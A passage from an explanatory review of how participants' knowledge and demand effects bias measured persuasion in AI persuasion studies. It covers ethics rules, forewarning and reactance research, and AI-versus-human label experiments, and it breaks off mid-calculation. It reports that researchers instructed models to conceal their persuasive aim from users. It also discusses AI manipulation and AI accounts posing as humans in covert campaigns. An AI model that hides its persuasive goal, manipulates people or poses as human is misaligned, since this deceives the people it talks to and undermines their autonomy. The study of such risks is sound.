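# Participant awareness, AI disclosure and demand effects in consented persuasion studies

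## What participants in a persuasion study are told, and why it matters

In AI persuasion studies, people talk with an AI system or read a message it has written, and researchers measure whether their opinions or choices change. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Universities, government institutes and AI companies run these studies to find out how strongly an AI could influence people, including against their own interests. Most studies use volunteers, who know that researchers are observing them and usually know that they are dealing with an AI. In some studies, they also know that the AI will try to change their minds.

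The target of a real influence campaign may know none of what study participants are told. So when a study finds weak persuasion, the AI may be a poor persuader, or what participants knew may have made them harder to persuade. Strong persuasion is ambiguous too, because participants sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect.

The direction of the error matters because measured persuasion already feeds into safety decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, and some developers set thresholds for manipulation in their safety policies. A developer whose model barely persuades test participants can cite that result as evidence that the model cannot do serious harm by influencing people.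 If consented studies underestimate the effect on unsuspecting people, this evidence is falsely reassuring, and the mistake may become apparent only after release. If they overestimate it, the more likely result is unnecessary safeguards or a delayed product.

### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. Coercion does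 not count as persuasion because it works through threats and other irresistible incentives. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Philosophers disagree on whether manipulation has to be hidden, which affects what consented studies can measure. Daniel Susser and co-authors define manipulation as intentional and covert influence. Klenk has offered counterexamples to the covertness requirement. El-Sayed and colleagues describe covertness as important in many accounts but leave it out of their own definition. If Susser and co-authors are right, a study that warns participants exactly what the AI is about to do does not measure manipulation. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, an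 AI can still manipulate a forewarned participant, for instance with a misleading statistic, and the warning changes only how often the AI succeeds.

### A study from the participant's side

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The team was from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The best models they tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, were at the frontier in May 2025 and are now well behind it, but the procedure is still a good example of how these studies work.

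Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were UK adults with accounts on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They each wrote a few sentences about the one thing they would change in the world, which let the researchers screen out careless respondents. They read on the consent form that the study might involve conversation with an AI model. Hackenburg and colleagues paraphrase this form rather than reprint it, so it is unclear how the form described the purpose of the research. They do reprint the debriefing, and its wording suggests that participants were learning of the persuasion aim for the first time.

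The participant then answered questions about her age, education, party and political knowledge, and about how much she trusted technologies like ChatGPT. Next, she saw a randomly chosen policy, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. She rated it on three scales from 0 to 100: whether she supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. She also explained her view in her own words.

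The researchers had instructed the model to persuade the participant to take a particular side of the issue, or to strengthen her support if she already agreed. They also told it, "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." When the chat opened, the model was to say hello and start persuading, using one of eight approaches that ranged from presenting facts and evidence to storytelling. She could leave after two turns with her full fee or continue for up to ten. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

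Immediately afterwards she answered the same three questions again. Then, in two of the three experiments, the researchers asked whether the messages had argued for or against the policy. In all three, she saw her earlier and later scores and had to explain any difference. This order makes sense because these questions would have made the purpose obvious if they had come before the second rating. In the debriefing, the researchers told her that they had set out to measure whether LLMs could persuade people on political issues, that an AI had written the messages, and that she could withdraw her data.

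The researchers kept the AI's aim out of the conversation, and apparently out of the consent form, but participants could still have guessed it. Someone who rates a policy, discusses it with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rates it again has good reason to suspect that the chatbot is meant to persuade them. Many participants also had previous experience to draw on. According to Prolific's account records, the 76,977 participations came from 42,357 different people, so about 34,600 participations, or 45 per cent, were by people who had already taken part at least once and had probably read a debriefing about AI persuasion at the end. The persuasion in these experiments was therefore only partly covert, although the researchers instructed every persuading model to conceal its goal.

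### Four things a participant may know

It helps to divide what a participant knows into four parts, because researchers can control each of them to some degree:

- that a study is under way (study awareness);
- what the study tests;
- that the conversation partner is an AI, which she may learn through AI-identity disclosure;
- that the AI is trying to persuade her, which she may learn through intent disclosure.

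Knowing what a study tests is different from knowing what the AI is trying to do, though the two are easily confused. A participant in the comparison group who chats with the AI about dogs may be quite sure that the researchers are studying persuasion, although nobody is trying to persuade her. Another participant may notice within a minute that the chatbot is promoting nuclear power, yet assume that the researchers want to know how fluent it is. The first participant can give the answer she thinks the researchers expect, while the second can resist the chatbot's attempt to persuade him.

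Telling participants that they are talking to an AI also differs from telling them that it is trying to persuade them. People use chatbots every day for recipes and spreadsheets, so knowing that their partner is a machine gives them no particular reason to suspect an agenda. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were in roughly this position when the chat began. They had read that they might talk to an AI, but no one had mentioned persuasion.

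### What research ethics rules allow

The Belmont Report (1979) is the basic statement of research ethics in the United States. A national commission wrote it after abuses in medical experiments became public. The commission held that people should be able to choose what happens to them, and that they need adequate information to do so. It also recognised that telling participants about some feature of a study can spoil the study. It accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions: the research must truly need it, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and the researchers must have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. The commission suggested that it is often enough to tell people that some features will not be revealed until the research is over.

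The commission added that researchers should always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. This rule is hard to apply to chatbot studies, because a participant may directly ask the chatbot whether it is trying to change her mind, and a model instructed to conceal its goal will presumably dodge the question or deny it. The commission was writing in 1979 and had no reason to consider whether a question to a chatbot that serves as the experimental treatment counts as a question to the researchers.

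The Common Rule, which governs research that US federal agencies conduct or support, turns these principles into requirements. Under section 46.116 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), investigators must normally state that the study involves research, explain its purposes and describe its procedures. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people, may let them omit or alter these elements if the study meets several conditions. The main ones are that:

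- the risk to participants is no more than minimal;
- the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise;
- the change does not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants receive the missing information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The board cannot alter the section's general requirements, including the rule that consent must begin with the key reasons someone might or might not want to join the research. An investigator probably could not meet that requirement while hiding the study. To permit research on people who don't know they are being studied, a board has to waive consent entirely, which the regulation allows on the same conditions as altering it. Such experiments are rare, though one team secretly ran an AI persuasion experiment on the discussion site Reddit.

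Psychologists also distinguish withholding information from lying. Radford University's *Deception in Research*, a guide for investigators, uses "deception" only for cases in which an investigator gives false information and intentionally misleads people about a key aspect of the study. Withholding the specific purpose is "incomplete disclosure". Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002), as Radford University quotes it, allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Researchers must give participants an explanation afterwards. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, from Brigham Young University's review board, asks investigators to explain the study's true purpose, the reason for any deception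 and whatever they withheld, as soon as feasible after participation.

The Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioural studies from its full requirements. According to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, a study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes qualifies only if they are told beforehand that they will be unaware of those purposes or misled about them, and agree to take part. Participants then know that the researchers are hiding something, which may leave them more suspicious than an ordinary consent form would.

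Under these rules, a consent-compatible design can hide a good deal from participants, but not the fact that they are in a study.

| What the participant may know | Must researchers disclose it to obtain consent? | What Hackenburg and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| That there is a study | Yes | Disclosed it on the consent form |
| What the study tests | Normally, but a board may let them wait until the debriefing | Explained the persuasion aim in the debriefing |
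| That the partner is an AI | Normally, as part of the procedures, with the same exception | Mentioned a possible conversation with an AI on the consent form |
| That the AI aims to persuade | Normally, as part of the purpose or procedures, with the same exception | Told the model to conceal it, then disclosed it in the debriefing |

Ethics rules limit how much a study can put at stake, as well as how much it can hide from participants. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal, then debriefed participants with a video and a compulsory quiz. They write that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they measured changes in belief and small commitments, some involving money, as stand-ins for harm. Even if a study of this kind concealed its purpose perfectly, it would not show whether the same techniques work when people have much more to lose.

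### How researchers measure the effect

The usual measure is the attitude scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues reversed the score on the "bad idea" question so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the side the AI was arguing for. They report their results in percentage points, each equal to one point on this scale.

A participant's change between the two ratings is a poor measure of persuasion by itself, because people answer a little differently the second time for many reasons, including having just spent several minutes thinking about the question. Researchers therefore use a computer to randomly assign people to the persuasive conversation or a comparison group. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference between their final ratings must come from what happened in the study. Most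 of the comparison group in these experiments had a placebo conversation with an AI about a topic such as cats, printed books or working from home. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the persuasion group minus the average in the comparison group. The researchers used the first ratings to make that estimate more precise.

On this measure, the average AI condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. When the team contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. These substantial effects came from people who knew they were in a study and had good reason to think they were talking to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based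 dialogue* (2026) later reported that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

Other studies use seven-point scales, donations or choices between products, and a difference in points on one scale means nothing on another. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average:

effect in SDs = (average of persuasion group − average of comparison group) ÷ SD

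An effect of 9.4 points on the 100-point scale would be about 0.31 standard deviations (SD) if the SD of answers were 30 points, and 0.47 SD if it were 20. Converting to SDs makes results comparable, but an effect can look larger just because participants held similar views to begin with.

Random assignment cancels influences that act equally on both groups, such as the small effect of answering the same question twice, but what participants know can affect the groups differently. A participant who hears ten arguments for net zero can work out which way the researchers might expect her answer to move, and she can also decide to resist. Someone in the other group who has been chatting about cats has no such cue and no arguments to resist.

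The point can be put more exactly. Let *k* stand for what participants know, and let *E*(*k*) be the average effect of a persuasive conversation on people with that knowledge. A consented study estimates *E*(informed). The quantity of interest for covert influence is *E*(unaware), and the bias is the difference:

bias = *E*(informed) − *E*(unaware)

When persuasion raises people's ratings, the study understates the effect on an unaware target if the bias is negative and overstates it if the bias is positive. Adding participants makes the estimate of *E*(informed) more precise but gives no information about the bias. To estimate the size of the bias, researchers have to vary what participants know or find a comparable group who lack that knowledge.

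### The effect of a conversation and the effect on a population

All the figures above are conversation effects: they describe the average change when a persuasive conversation takes place. The population effect is the average change across everyone a campaign targets, including those who never open the chat or who leave after one line. If people who skip the conversation do not change their views, the two are related simply:

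population effect = share of targets who have the conversation × average effect on those who have it

Suppose 5 per cent of the people a campaign targets have a full conversation with a chatbot, and it moves them by 9.4 points. The average effect across everyone targeted is then 0.47 points. The 5 per cent is hypothetical, and the real share could be far lower for an unsolicited political chatbot or far higher for an assistant that people already consult every day. The people who choose to talk may also be easier or harder to move than paid volunteers, so a campaign cannot assume that it would move them by 9.4 points.

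Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results. Their AI was most persuasive in long conversations full of factual claims, and they question how many people would sustain such conversations about politics outside a paid survey. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, also calls the real-world impact uncertain. The study's participants did stay well beyond the two turns required for payment, which suggests some genuine interest, but they had already set aside time to complete a survey.

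Researchers need to adjust a conversation effect from a consented study for what the participants knew. For a population effect, they also need to estimate how many people the conversation would reach, which they cannot do from a study that recruits and pays all its participants. Concealment may also affect that number, since people who learn at the start that a chatbot is trying to win their vote can close the window.

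## How awareness could raise or lower measured persuasion

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied how people behave when they know that someone is trying to persuade them or is studying them. Some of their theories imply that a consented study of AI persuasion would underestimate the effect, because informed participants resist more than unaware people would. Others imply that it would overestimate the effect, because participants are more attentive, trusting or obliging than people in ordinary life. Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same conversation.

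### Recognising the attempt

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. In their model, people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, then use this knowledge to cope with new attempts to persuade them. Friestad and Wright had advertisers and salespeople in mind. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes how the model has since spread well beyond marketing.

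In a chatbot study, a participant might start by treating the chatbot's claims as information, then realize that it is trying to persuade her, perhaps because of a line on the consent form or its third argument in a row for the same side. She would then reinterpret what she had already read, so that a statistic about heating bills looked chosen to win her over and a friendly remark looked like flattery. She would discount both and wonder what the chatbot had left out. Someone unaware of the chatbot's aim would accept more of what it said, so the study would underestimate its effect on unaware people.

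However, people do not reject every persuasion attempt they recognise. A participant may notice that the chatbot is arguing for one side but decide that it is arguing fairly, or she may think less of the chatbot and still change her mind. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. After the second of four conversations, the researchers revealed that the chatbot could use these signals. Participants rated the later conversations as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as far as before. Because the disclosure always came at the same point, fatigue could explain the lower ratings, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate change in persuasion.

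### Warnings and counterarguing

Research on forewarning tests a more specific mechanism, in which a person who learns that a persuasive message is coming rehearses her own reasons, prepares objections, and then looks for faults in the message as she hears it. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled the experiments on such warnings in two meta-analyses, one of attitudes after the message and one of attitudes after the warning but before the message. A negative number in the table means the warning made people less favourable to the message's position.

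| Comparison | Average difference (SD) | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Warned against unwarned people, after both heard the message | −0.38 | 17 |
| The same, on topics with immediate personal consequences | −0.92 | 6 |
| The same, on less involving topics | −0.01 | 6 |
| The same, with a distracting task between warning and message | 0.20, not clearly different from zero | 3 |
| People who received both warning and message against people who received neither | 0.21 | 7 |
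| Warned against unwarned people, before any message | 0.37 | 20 |

Warned people were still persuaded, by 0.21 SD. If unwarned people moved 0.38 SD further, they moved about 0.59 SD in total, and the warning removed almost two thirds of the effect. This calculation is rough because only five experiments contributed to both figures, but it suggests that the bias could be large.

The effect of a warning also depends heavily on whether the topic affects participants personally. In several of the experiments that varied involvement, researchers told students that a new university policy, such as compulsory final examinations, would take effect either immediately or years later. Warnings produced strong resistance when the policy would affect the students themselves and almost none when it would not. Distraction reduces this resistance, since people need time and attention to prepare objections.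 In two experiments that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977, students listed their thoughts between the warning and the message. The message backfired, leaving them about 0.75 SD further from its position than students who had received neither the warning nor the message.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned policies at random, and many of their participants probably had little at stake in the policy they were given. Forewarning theory therefore predicts a modest bias in a study like theirs and a much larger one in a study about participants' own savings or their children's vaccinations, where successful manipulation would also do more harm.

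These numbers should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, the unwarned people in these experiments also were research participants, so the comparison estimates the effect of disclosing persuasive intent, not the effect of knowing one is in a study. Second, the messages were fixed texts or recordings. A chatbot can reply to a participant's objections, often with more evidence, which might make those objections less protective than they were in the older research.

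The last row of the table seems to contradict the rest. Before hearing the message, warned people moved towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people who expect to be swayed avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance. The shift was larger when the announced source was an expert (0.71 SD), and it almost disappeared when the researchers said they had cancelled the message. If participants give their first rating after learning what the AI will argue, they may already have moved, and a before-and-after comparison will miss that part of the change. Researchers can avoid this by taking the first rating before they disclose anything.

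### Reactance

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966) gives another reason why a warning might produce resistance. People value their freedom to hold their own opinions. When they learn that someone intends to change an opinion, they feel that this freedom is threatened and restore it by keeping the opinion or shifting it in the opposite direction. They can do this without thinking about the topic or even knowing what it is. As with counterarguing, a study that discloses the AI's intent would underestimate the AI's effect on people unaware of that intent.

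The two theories differ on which warnings should produce the most resistance. If reactance were the main cause, announcing an intent to persuade should produce more resistance than naming the topic and position. Wood and Quinn found almost no difference (−0.45 SD for warnings of intent alone and −0.42 SD for warnings of topic and position). The distraction result is also hard to explain by reactance, which should persist when people are distracted. But few of the experiments checked whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, and Wood and Quinn left the question open.

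Reactance may depend more on the persuader's manner than on what people know about the persuader's aims. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes a research synthesis which found that forceful wording makes people feel their freedom is threatened and makes persuasion less likely. A polite chatbot might therefore provoke little reactance even in someone who is fully aware that it is meant to persuade them.

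### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Telling participants that they are talking to an AI could bias a study's measure of persuasion in either direction. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, describes the rival accounts of how disclosure might matter. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. A participant with this tendency who catches one doubtful claim may dismiss everything else the chatbot says. She would have been more forgiving if she believed she was talking to a person, so the study would underestimate how well the same AI could persuade her while posing as one.

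The machine heuristic could instead raise persuasion. It is a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are objective, accurate and free of political motives, and so accept their claims with less checking. Researchers can strengthen this assumption unintentionally. For example, participants in the original version of the conspiracy experiments read that they would talk to a neutral AI system. People may also feel less defensive with a machine because they don't fear being judged stupid for changing their minds. An AI label could therefore lower both a participant's trust and her urge to argue back, and theory alone cannot settle which effect matters more.

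Deference to AI may explain part of the persuasive effect, but probably not most of it. If it explained most of the effect, people who distrust AI should barely change their minds. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust in technologies like ChatGPT on a seven-point scale. For each additional point of trust, conspiracy belief fell by about 2.1 points more on a 100-point scale, but the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one SD below average. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments did not randomly assign trust, and people who distrust AI are likely to differ in other ways.

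The direction of this bias matters only if the people targeted outside the study do not know they are dealing with an AI, as in covert campaigns where AI accounts pose as people. Someone who asks a commercial assistant about politics knows that it is a machine, just as a study participant does, so the AI label creates no difference between them.

### The good subject

All the mechanisms so far concern the participant's view of the persuader, but Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, was interested in the participant's view of the researcher. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) describes how Orne asked acquaintances for a favour, then told them it was to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, typically asked "Where?" In another trial, an experimenter gave people about 2,000 sheets of random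 digits to add up, took away their watches and said that he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before they did.

These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they led Orne to argue that participants in experiments want the research to succeed and want to be "good subjects". They look for clues to the hypothesis and tend to behave in ways that support it. Orne called the sum of these clues the demand characteristics of an experiment. He noted that when researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, even the dullest student can tell that a change is expected. Most AI persuasion studies have this structure, and the expected change would seem to be movement towards the AI's side. Demand characteristics would then make a study overestimate persuasion.

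Orne and Karl Scheibe tested the idea more rigorously. They left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group first signed alarming release forms and received a panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. They told the other group that it was a control group. Neither group was deprived of anything, yet the groups differed on 13 of 14 measures in the direction Orne and Scheibe had predicted the forms and button would produce.

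Participants in such a study are not necessarily pretending. Orne thought that people play the role of the good subject largely without being conscious of it, and Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, argue that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences. They also separate participants' awareness of the hypothesis from their motivation to comply with it and the strategy they use to do so. This helps to explain why participants who guess that a study is about persuasion can respond in opposite ways. Some may want to help the researchers, while others may want to prove that a chatbot cannot manipulate them. Orne also suspected that very obvious clues often backfire because people become so conscious of the expected answer that they overcorrect in trying to be honest. Demand effects would then lower measured persuasion in the studies that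 state their purpose most plainly.

### Attention and borrowed trust

Paid participants probably also read more carefully than people usually do. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues excluded 297 people who failed an attention check or never reached it, and in both experiments they excluded anyone using a mobile device. People who half-read a chatbot's answer on a phone take in fewer of its arguments, so a study of attentive participants at computers would overestimate how much the conversation changes such people's minds. But attention also makes people better able to object, as the distraction experiments show. Attention should therefore increase persuasion most clearly among participants who do not suspect the AI's aim.

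A university's name may also make participants less suspicious. Orne observed that people accept almost any request from a reputable investigator because they assume it serves a legitimate purpose. Participants may similarly assume that a university would not let its chatbot lie to them, and so believe claims that they would check if a stranger made them online. This would again lead to an overestimate of persuasion. But some participants have learned to expect deception. One told Orne, "Psychologists always lie!", and people who have been debriefed after a few earlier studies have some reason to agree.

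### Separating true change from reporting

The mechanisms fall into two groups. Some alter how far participants change their minds, and others alter only the answers they give:

measured effect = true change under the study's disclosures + change in reporting only

As before, *E*(informed) is the true change. Let *R*, the reporting part, be the amount by which participants in the persuasion group overstate their change, minus the same amount in the comparison group. If both groups exaggerate equally, *R* is zero. A demand effect counts toward *E*(informed) if it changes participants' minds, and toward *R* if they only give the answer they think the researchers want.

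Removing *R* would still leave the gap between participants and an unaware target. The total error is therefore:

measured effect − *E*(unaware) = *R* + [*E*(informed) − *E*(unaware)]

The term in brackets is the bias defined earlier. Counterarguing and reactance make it negative, while extra attention and borrowed trust make it positive.

Suppose a chatbot would move an unaware target's opinion by 12 points. Participants in a study suspect its aim and argue back, so their opinions move by only 8. They also sense that the researchers hope for a change, so they report 4 points more than they moved. The study measures 12 points, which is right for the unaware target only because the two errors cancel. If the researchers then eliminate the over-reporting, perhaps by measuring opinions later in an apparently unrelated survey, they will find 8 points. That figure describes the participants more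 accurately, but it underestimates the effect on the unaware target by a third, so correcting only one error has made the estimate of that effect worse.

### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about what should happen when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Mechanism | Expected error in a consented study | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | Underestimate | Intent disclosure weakens persuasion, mainly among people who had not already guessed the aim |
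| Counterarguing | Underestimate | Warnings weaken persuasion most on personally important topics, and hardly at all when people are distracted |
| Reactance | Underestimate | Announcing an intent to persuade causes more resistance than naming the topic and side, and forceful wording adds to it |
| Algorithm aversion | Underestimate, if the real target thinks the AI is human | The same message persuades less with an AI label than with a human one |
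| Machine heuristic | Overestimate, if the real target thinks the AI is human | The same message persuades more with an AI label, especially among people who trust AI |
| Good subject | Usually an overestimate | Participants' answers follow whatever they believe the researchers expect |
| Paid attention | Overestimate, if participants do not suspect the aim | People outside a study who have the same conversation change their minds less |
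| Borrowed trust | Overestimate | The same chatbot persuades less without a university's name behind it |

A null result is hard to interpret because opposing effects can cancel out. Suppose researchers tell half their participants that the AI will try to persuade them, and both halves change their views by the same amount. The disclosure may have had no effect, or it may have made participants argue back harder while also making the hypothesis clearer to those who wanted to help confirm it. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary what participants believe about the hypothesis separately from what they believe about the AI's aim.

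## Experiments that label the persuader as AI or human

Algorithm aversion and the machine heuristic lead to opposite predictions about how people respond when they learn that a persuader is an AI. Researchers can test these predictions by giving all participants the same text, or a conversation with the same model, and changing only what they tell participants about its author. The arguments are then about equally good under each label, so if one group's attitudes change more than another's, the label is the likely reason.

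Most comparisons of AI with human persuaders instead use messages that the AI and the people wrote themselves, so the quality of the arguments changes along with the author. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven such studies with 17,422 participants. They found almost no average difference between LLMs and people (0.02 SD), although the results varied widely between studies. Some of this variation could come from what participants knew about the author. Hölbling and colleagues recorded features such as the model, the topic, the length of the message and whether participants could reply, but not whether participants had been told that they were dealing with an AI. With only 12 effect estimates, they would probably have missed an influence of disclosure anyway. None of the three factors they did test was statistically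 significant by itself.

### Written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested authorship labels on political messages. They recruited Americans through Prolific in July 2024, described the study as a public opinion survey, and analysed the answers of 1,601 people who passed an attention check. Each participant rated their support for one of four proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The proposals concerned geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Participants then read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of the proposal and rated their support again. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a policy expert had written it, and a third read nothing about the author.

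Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made little difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among people who saw the AI label, 95 per cent believed what they had read about the author, as did 89 per cent of those who saw the human label, so disbelief does not explain this result.

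However, the experiment does not rule out a modest effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from −2.89 to 0.80 points, so the AI label could have reduced the message's average effect by almost 30 per cent. When Gallegos and colleagues removed the people who had not believed their label, the difference grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. Older participants moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that was only just significant. Party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI did not detectably change the label's effect.

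The 9.74-point increase is less certain than the comparison between labels. Everyone in the experiment read a persuasive message, so some of the increase may be a demand effect. Demand effects would distort the comparison only if they differed between the labels.

In the group without a label, 39 per cent of participants thought that a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought that an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the group as a whole cannot be treated as unaware of the AI. Gallegos and colleagues regard this group as the best baseline for judging a labelling law, since people would otherwise see unlabelled text. The group given the human label better shows what happens when an AI passes as a person, though the label described a policy expert, and few fake accounts could claim that authority.

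Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the style of the messages kept the AI label from making them less persuasive. They had instructed GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, and readers can find a factual argument convincing whoever wrote it. They expect that the label would weaken a message more if it relied on sounding personal and human.

Labels have a clearer effect on images. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. A photograph supports a claim because a camera recorded something that happened, and the label removes that reason for believing it. An argument about athletes' salaries does not depend on its author in the same way. News headlines are closer to photographs, since readers usually have to trust that someone checked the story. *People are skeptical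 of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubt headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines are true or written by a person, because they assume that AI did all the work.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label lowered the credibility of true science texts and raised the credibility of false ones. If the same holds for persuasion, a label would make an honest AI less persuasive and a dishonest one more persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues could not have detected this pattern because they corrected the factual errors in their messages before showing them to participants. However, credibility is only a rough guide to persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how much the messages persuade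 them.

Participants may also miss the label. In a German study of nutrition information, only about 42 per cent noticed the label. If a label affects only the people who notice it, a 5-point difference among them would average about 2 points across the whole group, which a study of ordinary size could easily fail to detect. A null result is therefore much more informative when the researchers have checked what participants believed, as Gallegos and colleagues did.

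### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In a conversation, people respond to their partner as well as to the argument, so the partner's identity might matter more. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people from Lucid, an online survey panel. Just over half described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the rest described a different belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and designed the screen to make a human partner seem plausible. They also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like tone.

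Confidence fell by about 10 points among people who had described a conspiracy theory and by about 5 points among the others. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the same data. It favoured a model without label and tone by about 518,000 to one over a model with six extra terms: the label, the tone and four interactions. Divided evenly among those terms, the evidence is about nine to one against each. This is a good reason to doubt that the label had a large effect, but it may still have had a small one.

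Based on a rough estimate from the published figures, the true difference between the two label groups is unlikely to be more than about 4 points. Boissin and colleagues estimated the difference between the two kinds of belief to within about 2.4 points either way, and the two label groups should have been similar enough in size to give about the same precision. The label's effect was also far from significant.

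Not everyone in the expert group believed that the expert was human. In their final comments, 45 per cent clearly described a human partner and 21 per cent suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they left out those who had suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group than the other group (47.5 per cent against 42.7 per cent), which could have made the two groups less alike, but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

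Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar procedure and reached a different result. They studied conspiracy theories about COVID-19 among people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the vaccine. Confidence in the theories fell by 12.9 points among people who thought they were talking to a person and by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, a gap of 5.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). It rose by 0.8 points in a comparison group that discussed the fire service with the chatbot. The researchers had expected the AI label to increase persuasion, because they thought people would feel less need to defend themselves against a machine.

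The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs discussed | Any conspiracy theory, or another belief that experts reject | Conspiracy theories about COVID-19 |
| People analysed | 955 from Lucid | 554 from Prolific, including a placebo group |
| Conversation | Two rounds with GPT-4o | Three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4 |
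| Description of the supposed human | An expert | A communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training |
| Writing style | Neutral for some participants, human-like for others | Human-like under both labels |
| People who doubted that the partner was human | Kept in the main analysis | Excluded |

Ballot and colleagues' main explanations are the topic and the date. Health affects people personally, and earlier research suggests that they are warier of AI when it gives medical advice. The public may also have become more suspicious of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. Other work supports the topic explanation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, describes three studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly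 offset this. The topic explanation would also fit the research on forewarning, in which people resisted most when the topic had consequences for them.

The last row of the table may explain as much as the topic does. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who finished the conversation under the human label, which left 182 in that group. They excluded nobody from the AI group for this reason, so it still contained people who would have been just as suspicious under the human label. If suspicious people are harder to persuade, the exclusion made the human label look more effective than it was.

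A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Let *d* be the average fall in confidence among the 87 excluded people. Across everyone who finished under the human label, the average fall would have been:

(182 × 12.94 + 87 × *d*) ÷ 269

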